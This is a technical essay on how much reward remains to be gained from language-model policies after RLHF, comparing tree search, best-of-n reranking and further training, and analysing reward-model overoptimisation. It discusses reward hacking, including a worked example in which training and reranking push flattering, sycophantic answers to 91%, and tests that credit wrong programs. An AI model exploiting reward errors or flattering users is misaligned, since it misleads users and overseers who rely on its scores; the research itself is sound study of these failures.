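Here V* is the value under the optimal policy. Under that policy, the KL penalty on each token exactly cancels the rise in value that the token brings, so every branch has the same Q and the search does not favor any of them. Reranking the policy's samples by raw reward would still increase the reward. If the value model is accurate, a large gain from this search means that training did not fully optimize its KL-penalized objective.

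Away from the optimum, Q values differ. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses the classical reinforcement learning result that a policy improves if it always takes the action with the highest Q value, computed for the original policy. This result assumes exact Q values.

The search does not pay for its own departure from the policy, though, because q penalises only the policy's departure from the reference.

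Liu and colleagues also had to approximate. They treated the reward as the goal being tested and assumed no access to it during search, so they replaced the final reward with the value model's prediction for the finished text. In the chatbot experiment, they dropped the KL penalty from the search because training had rescaled rewards batch by batch and adjusted β, so they could no longer put the penalty and the predicted value on a common scale. They warn that dropping the penalty increases the risk of reward hacking, in which the search exploits errors in the reward.

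### Results on sentiment, toxicity and chat

For the sentiment and toxicity tasks, the policy was GPT-2 Large, which continued a prompt with up to 20 tokens. The training rewards came from an off-the-shelf classifier for sentiment and from Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, for toxicity. The chatbot was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a reward model that was trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

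| Task | PPO policy | Reranked by value model | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, success rate | 52.4% | 51.5% (n = 50) | 86.7% |
| Negative sentiment, success rate | 65.3% | 65.6% (n = 50) | 91.1% |
| Toxicity, lower is better | 0.188 | 0.178 (n = 20) | 0.124 |
| Chat, mean reward | 1.718 | not reported | 1.753 |

The toxicity score is the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Search cut it by 34%, compared with 5% for reranking.

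Human judges agreed that search moved sentiment in the desired direction, preferring its texts on that criterion by 22 points for positive sentiment and 18 for negative. But for negative sentiment, they more often found the plain PPO text more relevant to the prompt (50% to 30%) and more fluent (44% to 34%).

The chatbot is the only case here with a reward model learned from human comparisons of answers, and search raised its reward by only 0.036. If the rewards are logits, that increase predicts that people would prefer the searched answer 50.9% of the time. In the human evaluation, search had a win rate 5 points higher than plain PPO. Search also always took the most-visited token while the PPO baseline sampled at random, so the comparison mixes two changes. The small gain in reward could mean that the policy had little reward left to claim, but an inaccurate value model or the missing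 KL penalty could also explain it.

### Reranking with the reward model

H_n could still have been above zero even though reranking with the value model gave flat results. H_n requires selecting the answer with the reward model, and PPO doesn't train the value model to match the reward on finished texts, so the value model may have ranked them poorly.

Liu and colleagues report the missing comparison in an appendix, but only for positive sentiment. They use the reward model to choose among samples from the original GPT-2 Large and, separately, from the PPO policy, which gives the same two-by-two design used for WebGPT and GopherCite.

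| Positive sentiment | One sample | Reranked by reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Before PPO** | 22.6% | 37.3% |
| **After PPO** | 52.4% | 72.2% |

Reranking therefore did find large gains in the trained policy, and they grew during training from 15 to 20 points. They also grew in log-odds (from 0.71 to 0.85), so the increase isn't just an effect of starting near zero. Unlike in WebGPT, training helped slightly more with reranking than without it.

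Search still beat reranking by 15 points, even though it didn't use the classifier that reranking relied on. If the classifier scored texts the same way for selection and evaluation, reranking failed only when all 50 samples failed, which happened 28% of the time. A policy that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a prompt would fail 50 times in a row only 8% of the time, so most of these failures must come from prompts where the policy succeeds less than 5% of the time. Search succeeded on many of those prompts.

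### Why search reaches rarer answers

Reranking can only return an answer that the policy has written in full. Suppose a good answer needs an unlikely word at four points, each with a probability of 10%. One sample in 10,000 contains all four, so 50 samples have a 0.5% chance of including such an answer. A method that can recognise each good word as it appears, and gets 50 tries at each point, finds all four about 98% of the time.

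Best-of-50 reranking moves the policy by at most 2.93 nats of KL divergence, however long the answer is. Picking the best of 50 draws at each of 20 tokens could move it by up to 59 nats. Mroueh's limit on the reward gain, for Gaussian rewards, would then rise from about 2.4 standard deviations to 10.8. Tree search doesn't pick tokens in exactly this way, but it can also select at every token. More selection also gives it more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

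These gains depend on recognising a promising start. In the four-word example, tree search would have no advantage if the value model rated every partial answer the same. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) states that tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-n if the signal at each step is informative. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says Monte Carlo tree search needs a reward model with at least 90% accuracy.

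Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that well-tuned best-of-n reranking is optimal for win rate under mild conditions on the policy and the reward model. Win rate doesn't measure the margin of each win, so search could still find much higher rewards without contradicting the theorem.

### The value model and the lookahead

To test whether the value model mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced it with the reward model inside the search. Positive success fell from 86.7% to 81.0%, and mean reward in the chatbot experiment was 1.700, slightly below plain PPO. A reward model normally learns from finished answers, whereas the value model learns from unfinished ones written by the same policy.

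Qiu and colleagues tested for this weakness in longer answers and found that a reward model's score for the first third of an answer correlated only weakly with its score for the whole answer. They instead scored partial answers by how much DPO had raised the probability of their tokens, giving earlier tokens more weight.

A simpler method, without a tree, takes the policy's 10 most probable candidates for each token, uses the value model to score the text with each one added, and samples one according to those scores. This one-step lookahead reached only 62.5% on positive sentiment and roughly halved the chatbot's mean reward, to 0.89. The full search used 50 simulations per token, but a search with 10, which is a fairer comparison, still reached 79.0%, so looking several tokens ahead clearly helped.

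A value model can also guide search by reweighting token probabilities. *MAVIS* (2025) notes that this can recover the exact optimal policy, but requires a value for every token in the vocabulary at each step. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) reduces the computation by scoring only the most probable tokens, or by generating text in blocks and extending the highest-value candidates. Token reweighting still samples, while block-level search pursues the highest value, so the two can give different headroom for the same policy and value model.

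Some of the gain from tree search came from choosing tokens less randomly. With one simulation and one branch per node, the method has no alternatives to compare and always writes the policy's most probable token. This succeeded 64.1% of the time, so about a third of the 34-point gain required no search. The diversity score for this setting was 0.04, the score 25 identical continuations would get. With more simulations and branches, success rose to 69% at 2, 79% at 10 and 87% at 50, while diversity returned to nearly the level of ordinary sampling.

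### More training instead of more search

Liu and colleagues first stopped training the sentiment policy after only 100 PPO steps, enough to match results from an earlier paper. They then trained it further and repeated the comparison.

| PPO training | Plain sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 steps | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 times more steps | 75.5% | 96.2% |
| 9 times more steps | 86.3% | 96.2% |

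The longest training run nearly matched what search had achieved with the original policy. PPO could therefore obtain much of the reward that search found with more training, as the argument about the penalised optimum suggested. But the extra training made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, rose from 3.57 to 4.12, while search on the original policy lowered it to 3.42.

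As training progressed, the gain from search fell from 34 points to 21 and then 10. This drop overstates how quickly search became less useful, because there were fewer failures left to fix. Search eliminated between 72% and 84% of the remaining failures at every stage.

### What the search costs

With 50 simulations per token, the search runs about 100 model evaluations for each token it generates, 50 of the policy and 50 of the value model. If both models are the same size, this takes about 100 times as much compute as plain sampling. Reusing part of the tree for the next token reduces this somewhat.

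Best-of-50 doesn't necessarily use much less compute. Qiu and colleagues count scoring an answer as taking the same compute as generating it, so 50 samples with a scorer as large as the policy also take about 100 times the compute of one unscored sample. Reranking is faster because all 50 samples can run in parallel. Tree search has to finish much of one simulation before choosing the next, and *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, identifies limited parallelism as a general constraint on tree search methods.

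For a developer who will generate many answers, the ninefold extra PPO training may be the better choice, because it is done once, while search multiplies the compute needed for every answer.

### Later searches over aligned models

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage over reranking in models trained with DPO. At each step, its method excludes tokens that have low probability under the DPO model, then picks the one whose probability DPO raised most relative to the supervised model. It needs no separate value model and doesn't look ahead.

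On prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference comparisons, four DPO models averaged a reward of 0.32 with greedy decoding, 0.44 with best-of-2 and 1.49 with the guided method. Best-of-2 uses the same compute as the guided method, which runs two models. But best-of-2 is a weak form of reranking, and the result doesn't rule out much larger gains at n = 50.

Berdoz and colleagues point out that the penalised optimum can favour the worse of two answers if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. Their guided method uses that preference only to exclude unlikely tokens, so it can also find reward that perfect training would have left unclaimed. The search on the sentiment policy included the KL penalty, so it was less likely to find such reward.

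More recent results with explicit reward models are mixed. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested two guided methods, ARGS and Controlled Decoding, on Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, using conversation prompts and questions from Reddit. ARGS combines the policy's token probabilities with reward-model scores for the unfinished answer, while Controlled Decoding uses a value function trained on the policy's samples.

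| Model and prompts | Plain decoding | ARGS | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, conversations | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Qwen, Reddit | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Llama, conversations | −0.24 | 1.87 | no improvement |
| Llama, Reddit | 1.62 | 2.97 | no improvement |

ARGS supports the finding that guided decoding can raise an aligned model's reward. Changing the reward that guided ARGS, while keeping the final scorer the same, added another 0.10 to 0.32 points. The failure on Llama does not fit the earlier result from Controlled Decoding that a value model guides better than a reward model, although Controlled Decoding uses no tree. Someone who tried only the method that failed would have concluded that the Llama model had no more reward to gain.

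These gains don't measure how much of their own training reward the Qwen and Llama models left unclaimed, because the reward models came from a different developer. The paper also reports no best-of-n results, so we can't tell whether search found gains that reranking would have missed. Qiu and colleagues did compare tree search with reranking at equal compute. Their method starts 128 partial answers, then repeatedly keeps the best quarter and writes four continuations of each. GPT-4 preferred its final answers to those from best-of-128 about 60–65% of the time, but Qiu and colleagues didn't measure the difference in reward.

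Repeating the PPO experiment on current models is difficult because many no longer come with a value model. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models are instead trained by comparing several answers to the same prompt. One can train a value model afterwards, as *ReST-RL* (2025) does for code by fitting it to a fixed policy.

*Unlocking the Critic* also tried to transfer the value model's knowledge to the policy. It froze the value model from a PPO run on mathematics and continued training the policy with that model's predictions as the only reward. The policy at first improved beyond ordinary PPO, but then lost the gain.

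## When the extra reward is reward-model error

Some of the reward that reranking and tree search find in a trained policy may come from the reward model's mistakes. Training has already made the policy more likely to write answers that the reward model overrates, and reranking with the same reward model favours those answers again. The same amount of unclaimed reward can therefore be worth less in real quality after training than before it. The evidence that training and reranking compound the error is largely indirect. Experiments that track overoptimisation against a simulated "true" reward have reported results for reinforcement learning and reranking separately, but not for reranking after reinforcement learning. WebGPT and GopherCite reranked a trained policy with the reward model used in its training, but their human ratings can't separate reward-model error from other causes, such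 as less varied answers.

### The same error, selected twice

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It shows that KL-penalised training and best-of-n reranking both make a behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. The paper treats the two methods separately, but their effects multiply when one follows the other.

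Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and the reward model wrongly gives each of these one point more than every other answer. With β = 0.5, perfect training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 45%. Picking the answer with the highest reward out of four from the trained policy raises it to 91%. Picking the same way from the reference policy gives a flattering answer 34% of the time.

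H_4 also grows in this example, from 0.24 before training to 0.46 after, and all of it is error. Someone who measured only the headroom might conclude that the policy had plenty left to learn.

### Overoptimisation against a gold reward

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

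The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance.

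The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at 6 nats, or about 1,100 samples, losing the whole gain would take 24 nats, or about 72 billion samples. Reranking a supervised model is therefore unlikely to erase its gains on average. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Its fitted curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, which a long training run can reach.

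Individual prompts are less predictable. One prompt Gao and colleagues used was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the highest-scoring by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

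The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without improving the gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was reward-model error. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They ran both methods from the supervised model and did not report reranking the PPO policies, so neither curve applies directly to a reranked PPO policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward. Training without a separate reward model can therefore still lead to overoptimization.

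### How far reranking moves a trained policy

The sample budget n measures only the selection that happens after training. Let π_n be the distribution of the best of n answers from the trained policy π. As noted earlier, its KL divergence from the reference policy has two parts:

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = KL(π_n ‖ π) + E_{y∼π_n}[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The usual formula, log n − (n−1)/n, covers only the first term on the right. The second term accounts for the effect of training and can be much larger. It is easy to estimate from the samples already drawn for H_n, by averaging each answer's log-ratio under the two models with the same weights that give the best-of-n reward.

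At the penalised optimum, an answer's log-ratio is its reward divided by β, minus a constant. The second term then equals the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy plus H_n/β. In the earlier Gaussian example, with β = 0.5 and n = 16, the total is 1.84 + 2.00 + 3.53 = 7.37 nats. Reaching the same average reward by reranking the reference policy would take about 7,000 samples, so "best of 16" greatly understates the combined optimisation from training and reranking.

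In WebGPT, training moved the policy by about 12 nats of KL divergence, and reranking added at most 3.17 more. But the total doesn't show where the reranked policy sits on either of Gao and colleagues' curves, because KL divergence isn't comparable between reranking and reinforcement learning. The proxy reward gives a better comparison. When gold reward was plotted against it, both methods followed a similar path, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later peaked at a higher gold reward.

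### What a point of headroom is worth

To convert headroom into real quality, Gao and colleagues' simplest model treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus independent error. If both are Gaussian, an answer one point above average in proxy reward is, on average,

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)]

points above average in gold reward. The variances are those among the policy's own answers to one prompt, and the same fraction converts H_n into a gain in gold reward. The table applies it to an invented policy.

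| Hypothetical policy | Gold variance | Error variance | Gold gain per point of headroom | H_16 | Gold gain at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| After training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.77 | 0.35 |

Training reduces the headroom by 29% and the real gain from reranking by 72%, so a study that reported only H_16 would miss most of the loss in real gain.

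Training need not change the variances this way. If rewards are Gaussian, training to the penalised optimum leaves both variances unchanged, so the conversion rate would stay at 0.5. The rate could fall if good answers approach a ceiling on quality, or if the reward model is less accurate on the new kinds of answers that training produces.

The assumption of independent errors also becomes less plausible after training. If the policy writes only high-scoring answers, the worse ones among them must get more of their score from error, so quality and error are negatively correlated. With the variances in the bottom row, a correlation of −0.5 reduces the conversion rate to zero. Reranking would still raise the proxy reward, but the selected answers would be no better than average, and a stronger negative correlation would make them worse than average.

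In the independent Gaussian model, a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average, so the model can't explain the falling curves, as Gao and colleagues point out. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps.

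### Rare but large errors

Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian can also make the gold reward fall. Suppose gold rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model overrates a random 1% of answers by 10 points and scores the rest exactly right.

| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Average gold reward of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.51 |
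| 64 | 47% | 1.32 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.83 |

Whenever the sample contains an answer that the reward model overrates, reranking picks that answer, and how good it really is depends mostly on luck. The usual tests of a reward model could easily miss this problem, because the model's scores are right 99% of the time.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites *Catastrophic Goodhart* for the finding that KL-regularised training can also fail when reward-model errors are heavy-tailed. If errors have no upper limit and large ones are common enough relative to high gold rewards, sampling more answers keeps turning up larger errors, and the average quality of the selected answer drifts back towards that of an unselected one.

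Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it appears to need a further condition, such as the true reward changing direction at most once as the proxy reward rises. In the example above, the gold reward rises, falls and rises again as n grows. By n = 10,000, the sample contains about 100 overrated answers, and reranking picks the best of them, with an average gold reward of about 2.5.

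### A limit on the damage

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the reward model's average overestimate that holds however its errors are distributed. Best-of-n reranking makes no answer more than n times as probable as before. So if the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on the policy's ordinary answers, it is at most nε² on the selected answers, and the average overestimate is at most √n × ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.4 at n = 64.

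The full bound from Huang and colleagues adds a term that shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The best n balances the two terms. They also construct cases in which the loss grows with √n, up to logarithmic factors, so no analysis could rule out that growth without further assumptions about the errors.

The bound applies to a trained policy too, but ε must then describe the reward model's errors on that policy's answers. Developers may know the reward model's accuracy only on the reference policy's answers. If training has made some answers up to w times more probable, training and reranking together can make the squared error on the selected answers up to n × w times as large as on the reference policy's answers. With n = 16 and w = 100, the worst-case average overestimate is 40 times the reference policy's ε, compared with 4 times for reranking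 alone.

### Softer selection

Regularised versions of best-of-n do not always pick the highest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives an answer with score r a weight of max{0, (r − λ)/β}. It sets the threshold λ so that the weights in a sample average 1, then draws fresh answers and accepts them with probability proportional to their weights.

For the four answers used earlier, with rewards 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8, and β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 and the weights are 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.4. If the policy produced only these four answers, equally often, the method would return them with probabilities of 0%, 15%, 25% and 60%. The expected proxy reward would be 1.49, compared with 1.00 for one sample and 1.80 for the best of four. The method's expected reward is 0.31 lower than that of the best of four, but the method relies less on any one score.

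For a fixed β, the guarantee for Huang and colleagues' method doesn't weaken as the sample grows. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model. As they drew more answers, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy did not fall in the same way. Someone still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the reward model's unknown error.

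Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where λ here controls how strongly it favours high rewards. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm sets λ, or n for ordinary reranking, using a calibration set with both proxy and true scores. In a synthetic test, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and corrupted the reward model only for the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. For n of about 50 or more, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. At n = 50, ordinary reranking picks from the corrupted range about 92% of the time, because that is how often the sample contains at least one answer from the top 5%.

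Further experiments used trained proxies and a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Tuning the amount of selection prevented the decline in true reward. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all. The same could be true of a policy already trained past its gold-reward peak, in which case even n = 2 would lower quality.

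These methods can improve the answers a developer serves, but they don't measure H_n, which requires taking the maximum. Reporting the gold reward under both kinds of selection would show how much of the headroom is safe to collect.

### Several reward models instead of one

An earlier remedy was to combine the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models and reversed 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and tried three ways to combine the scores:

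- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, and answer B scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. A has the higher mean, 1.37 to 1.10, but B has the higher minimum, 1.0 to 0.2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts B ahead, but only by 1.10 to 1.03.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of reward models to rerank up to 12,500 answers from a supervised model. The ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single proxy reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% without noise. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance among its scores did not lead to overoptimisation. Taking the mean did when labels were noisy, because one model that badly overrates an answer can still raise the mean.

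With PPO, taking the minimum reward across an ensemble of reward models or penalising the ensemble's variance reduced overoptimisation, but both methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. This broadly agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty acts like early stopping.

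In the noisy-label runs of the same experiment, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean score, but only by about 20% when it optimised a score that penalised disagreement. This suggests that a developer could look for reward-model error by comparing how much the models disagree on ordinary and selected answers from a trained policy. If they disagree much more on the selected answers, part of the headroom probably comes from errors specific to individual models.

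### What a held-out reward model can detect

Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. The same limit applies to a held-out reward model, which scores the selected answers but takes no part in training or selection. For example, the error variance of 0.8 from the earlier table could consist of 0.4 that both models share and 0.4 specific to the training reward model, with the gold variance still at 0.2.

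Each extra point from the training reward model then adds 0.6 points on the held-out model, of which only 0.2 is true gain and the rest is error the two models share. Scoring with the held-out model therefore reveals that 40% of the headroom is spurious, but another 40% is also spurious and goes undetected.

Averaging five reward models with a shared error would raise the true gain per point from 0.2 to about 0.29. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.33. This assumes that the models' separate errors are independent, which is optimistic for models trained on the same comparisons.

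If the gain from reranking shrinks a lot when a held-out reward model scores the same answers, that is strong evidence of reward-model error, provided both models use the same scale. A small drop is weaker evidence that the headroom is real, because the two models may share mistakes. They may have started from the same pretrained model, been trained on the same labels or learned the same biases from human judges. A held-out model is more informative if it is built from a different pretrained model and trained on fresh comparisons. Those comparisons should include answers from the trained policy, ideally ones that reranking selected.

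Similar average scores can also hide disagreement in the upper tail. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards during training. Late in training, the distributions diverged in ways the averages did not capture. Reranking selects from the upper tail, so a useful check has to score the selected answers.

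Gao and colleagues' gold reward has a similar weakness. They note that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so results with a simulated judge may not carry over to people. Their design also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Fresh comparisons

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers can correct errors that training has exposed. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d over k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that the coefficients a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds.

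Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. Retraining the reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked best, but the gains levelled off after three rounds.

Restarting each round from the supervised model was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest trained policy, its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. They attribute this partly to falling entropy. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes many short steps, because the policy had already overoptimised in the first round.

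Reranking such a policy's answers with a better reward model could run into the same problem. If nearly all of the answers share a flaw, the new reward model may correctly give them low scores, but the sample may still contain nothing better to select, so the headroom would be small.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what a fixed set of comparisons can achieve. In their model, the gain in gold reward is at most

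σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K is the KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit covers any policy that gets its information from those comparisons, so it applies to training and reranking combined. With 16,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 5.8 nats. Moving further than that wouldn't raise the limit, whichever step did the moving. The model treats the quality of each answer as independent, so comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset, whereas real reward models do generalise to new answers.

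Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but √(log M) was the better fit for the larger proxies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is already tuned to follow instructions, but its training did not use the proxies, and the researchers leave policy training to future work.

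A small addition to these designs would test compounding directly. Researchers could save several checkpoints of a PPO policy during training, rerank each checkpoint's answers with the reward model used for training, and score the selected answers with the gold model. If the errors compound, later checkpoints should gain less gold reward per point of H_n, and their gold reward should peak at a smaller n.

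## Mathematics and code, where answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a known answer or a set of tests can replace the learned reward model. This removes most of the reward-model error, so the effect of lost diversity on reranking is easier to see. After reinforcement learning, models usually solve more problems at the first attempt, but some solve fewer than before when given a hundred or more attempts per problem. Part of the fall in headroom for these models comes from good answers they now rarely give.

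Tests can give credit to incorrect programs. A program that prints "no" for every input can pass about half the tests of a yes-or-no problem, and an incorrect program can pass every test if the tests cover too few cases. Training and reranking can both favor such programs.

### Code before and after reinforcement learning

*The Best of N Worlds* (October 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model for writing code, on 2,490 programming-contest problems from CodeContests. The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. With this partial credit, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but it fell to 9.2% when the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test.

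They then drew 256 programs for each test problem, using 276 held-out CodeContests problems and a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

| Problems and policy | One sample | Best of 128 | H_128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, before RL | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.393 |
| CodeContests, one pass over the data | 0.397 | 0.688 | 0.291 |
| CodeContests, four passes | 0.428 | 0.696 | 0.268 |
| LiveCodeBench, before RL | 0.266 | 0.598 | 0.332 |
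| LiveCodeBench, one pass | 0.339 | 0.586 | 0.247 |
| LiveCodeBench, four passes | 0.361 | 0.609 | 0.248 |

One pass of training lowered the headroom on CodeContests by 0.102, because the single-answer reward rose by 0.080 and the best-of-128 reward fell by 0.022. That fall equals about six of the 276 problems, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. On LiveCodeBench, the drop in best-of-128 reward disappeared with longer training.

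Partial credit inflates these figures somewhat. Before training, the best of 128 programs had an average reward of 0.710, but only 54.1% of problems had a fully correct program among the 128. On the rest, the best program passed about 37% of the tests on average. Counting only fully correct programs reduces the initial headroom on CodeContests from 0.393 to 0.330.

### The same low headroom, with and without a loss

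H_n alone can't distinguish a policy that has only improved from one that has improved but also lost answers. Suppose three policies each face ten problems, and each policy has the same chance of success on every problem it can solve.

| Hypothetical policy | Problems it can solve | Success per attempt | One sample | Best of 64 | H_64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
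| Trained, nothing lost | 8 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Trained, two problems lost | 6 | 90% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The top two policies have the same best-of-64 reward, so the drop in headroom between them comes entirely from better single answers. The bottom policy has the lowest headroom, but only because it can no longer solve two of the problems. From H_64 alone, it would look like the most completely trained policy. Comparing its best-of-64 reward with the value before training reveals the loss.

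### Success within k attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied many models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and compared each with the model it started from. They sampled both at temperature 0.6, drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and measured pass@n, or success within n attempts.

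The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts at the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, another model solved one new problem after training but failed four it had solved before.

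Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | H_256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 |

During the first 150 steps, headroom fell almost entirely because single answers improved. Over the next 300 steps it fell by another 7.6 points, 4.4 of which came from problems the model could no longer solve in 256 attempts. Someone tracking only H_256 would therefore see steady progress in the later part of the run, even though the model lost more at 256 attempts than it gained at one.

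The loss depends on the training method and how long training runs. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly beat the starting model at 256 attempts on these problems.

A lower effective temperature doesn't fully explain the loss either. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the starting model's, but this helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 substantially. This fits Kirk and colleagues' earlier finding that a stronger penalty did not preserve variety.

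Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers had the opposite effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its starting model at every number of attempts, presumably because it learned solutions it would rarely have produced on its own. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current reinforcement learning mainly preserves the starting model's range of solutions, in mathematics and elsewhere.

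### Are the crossings real?

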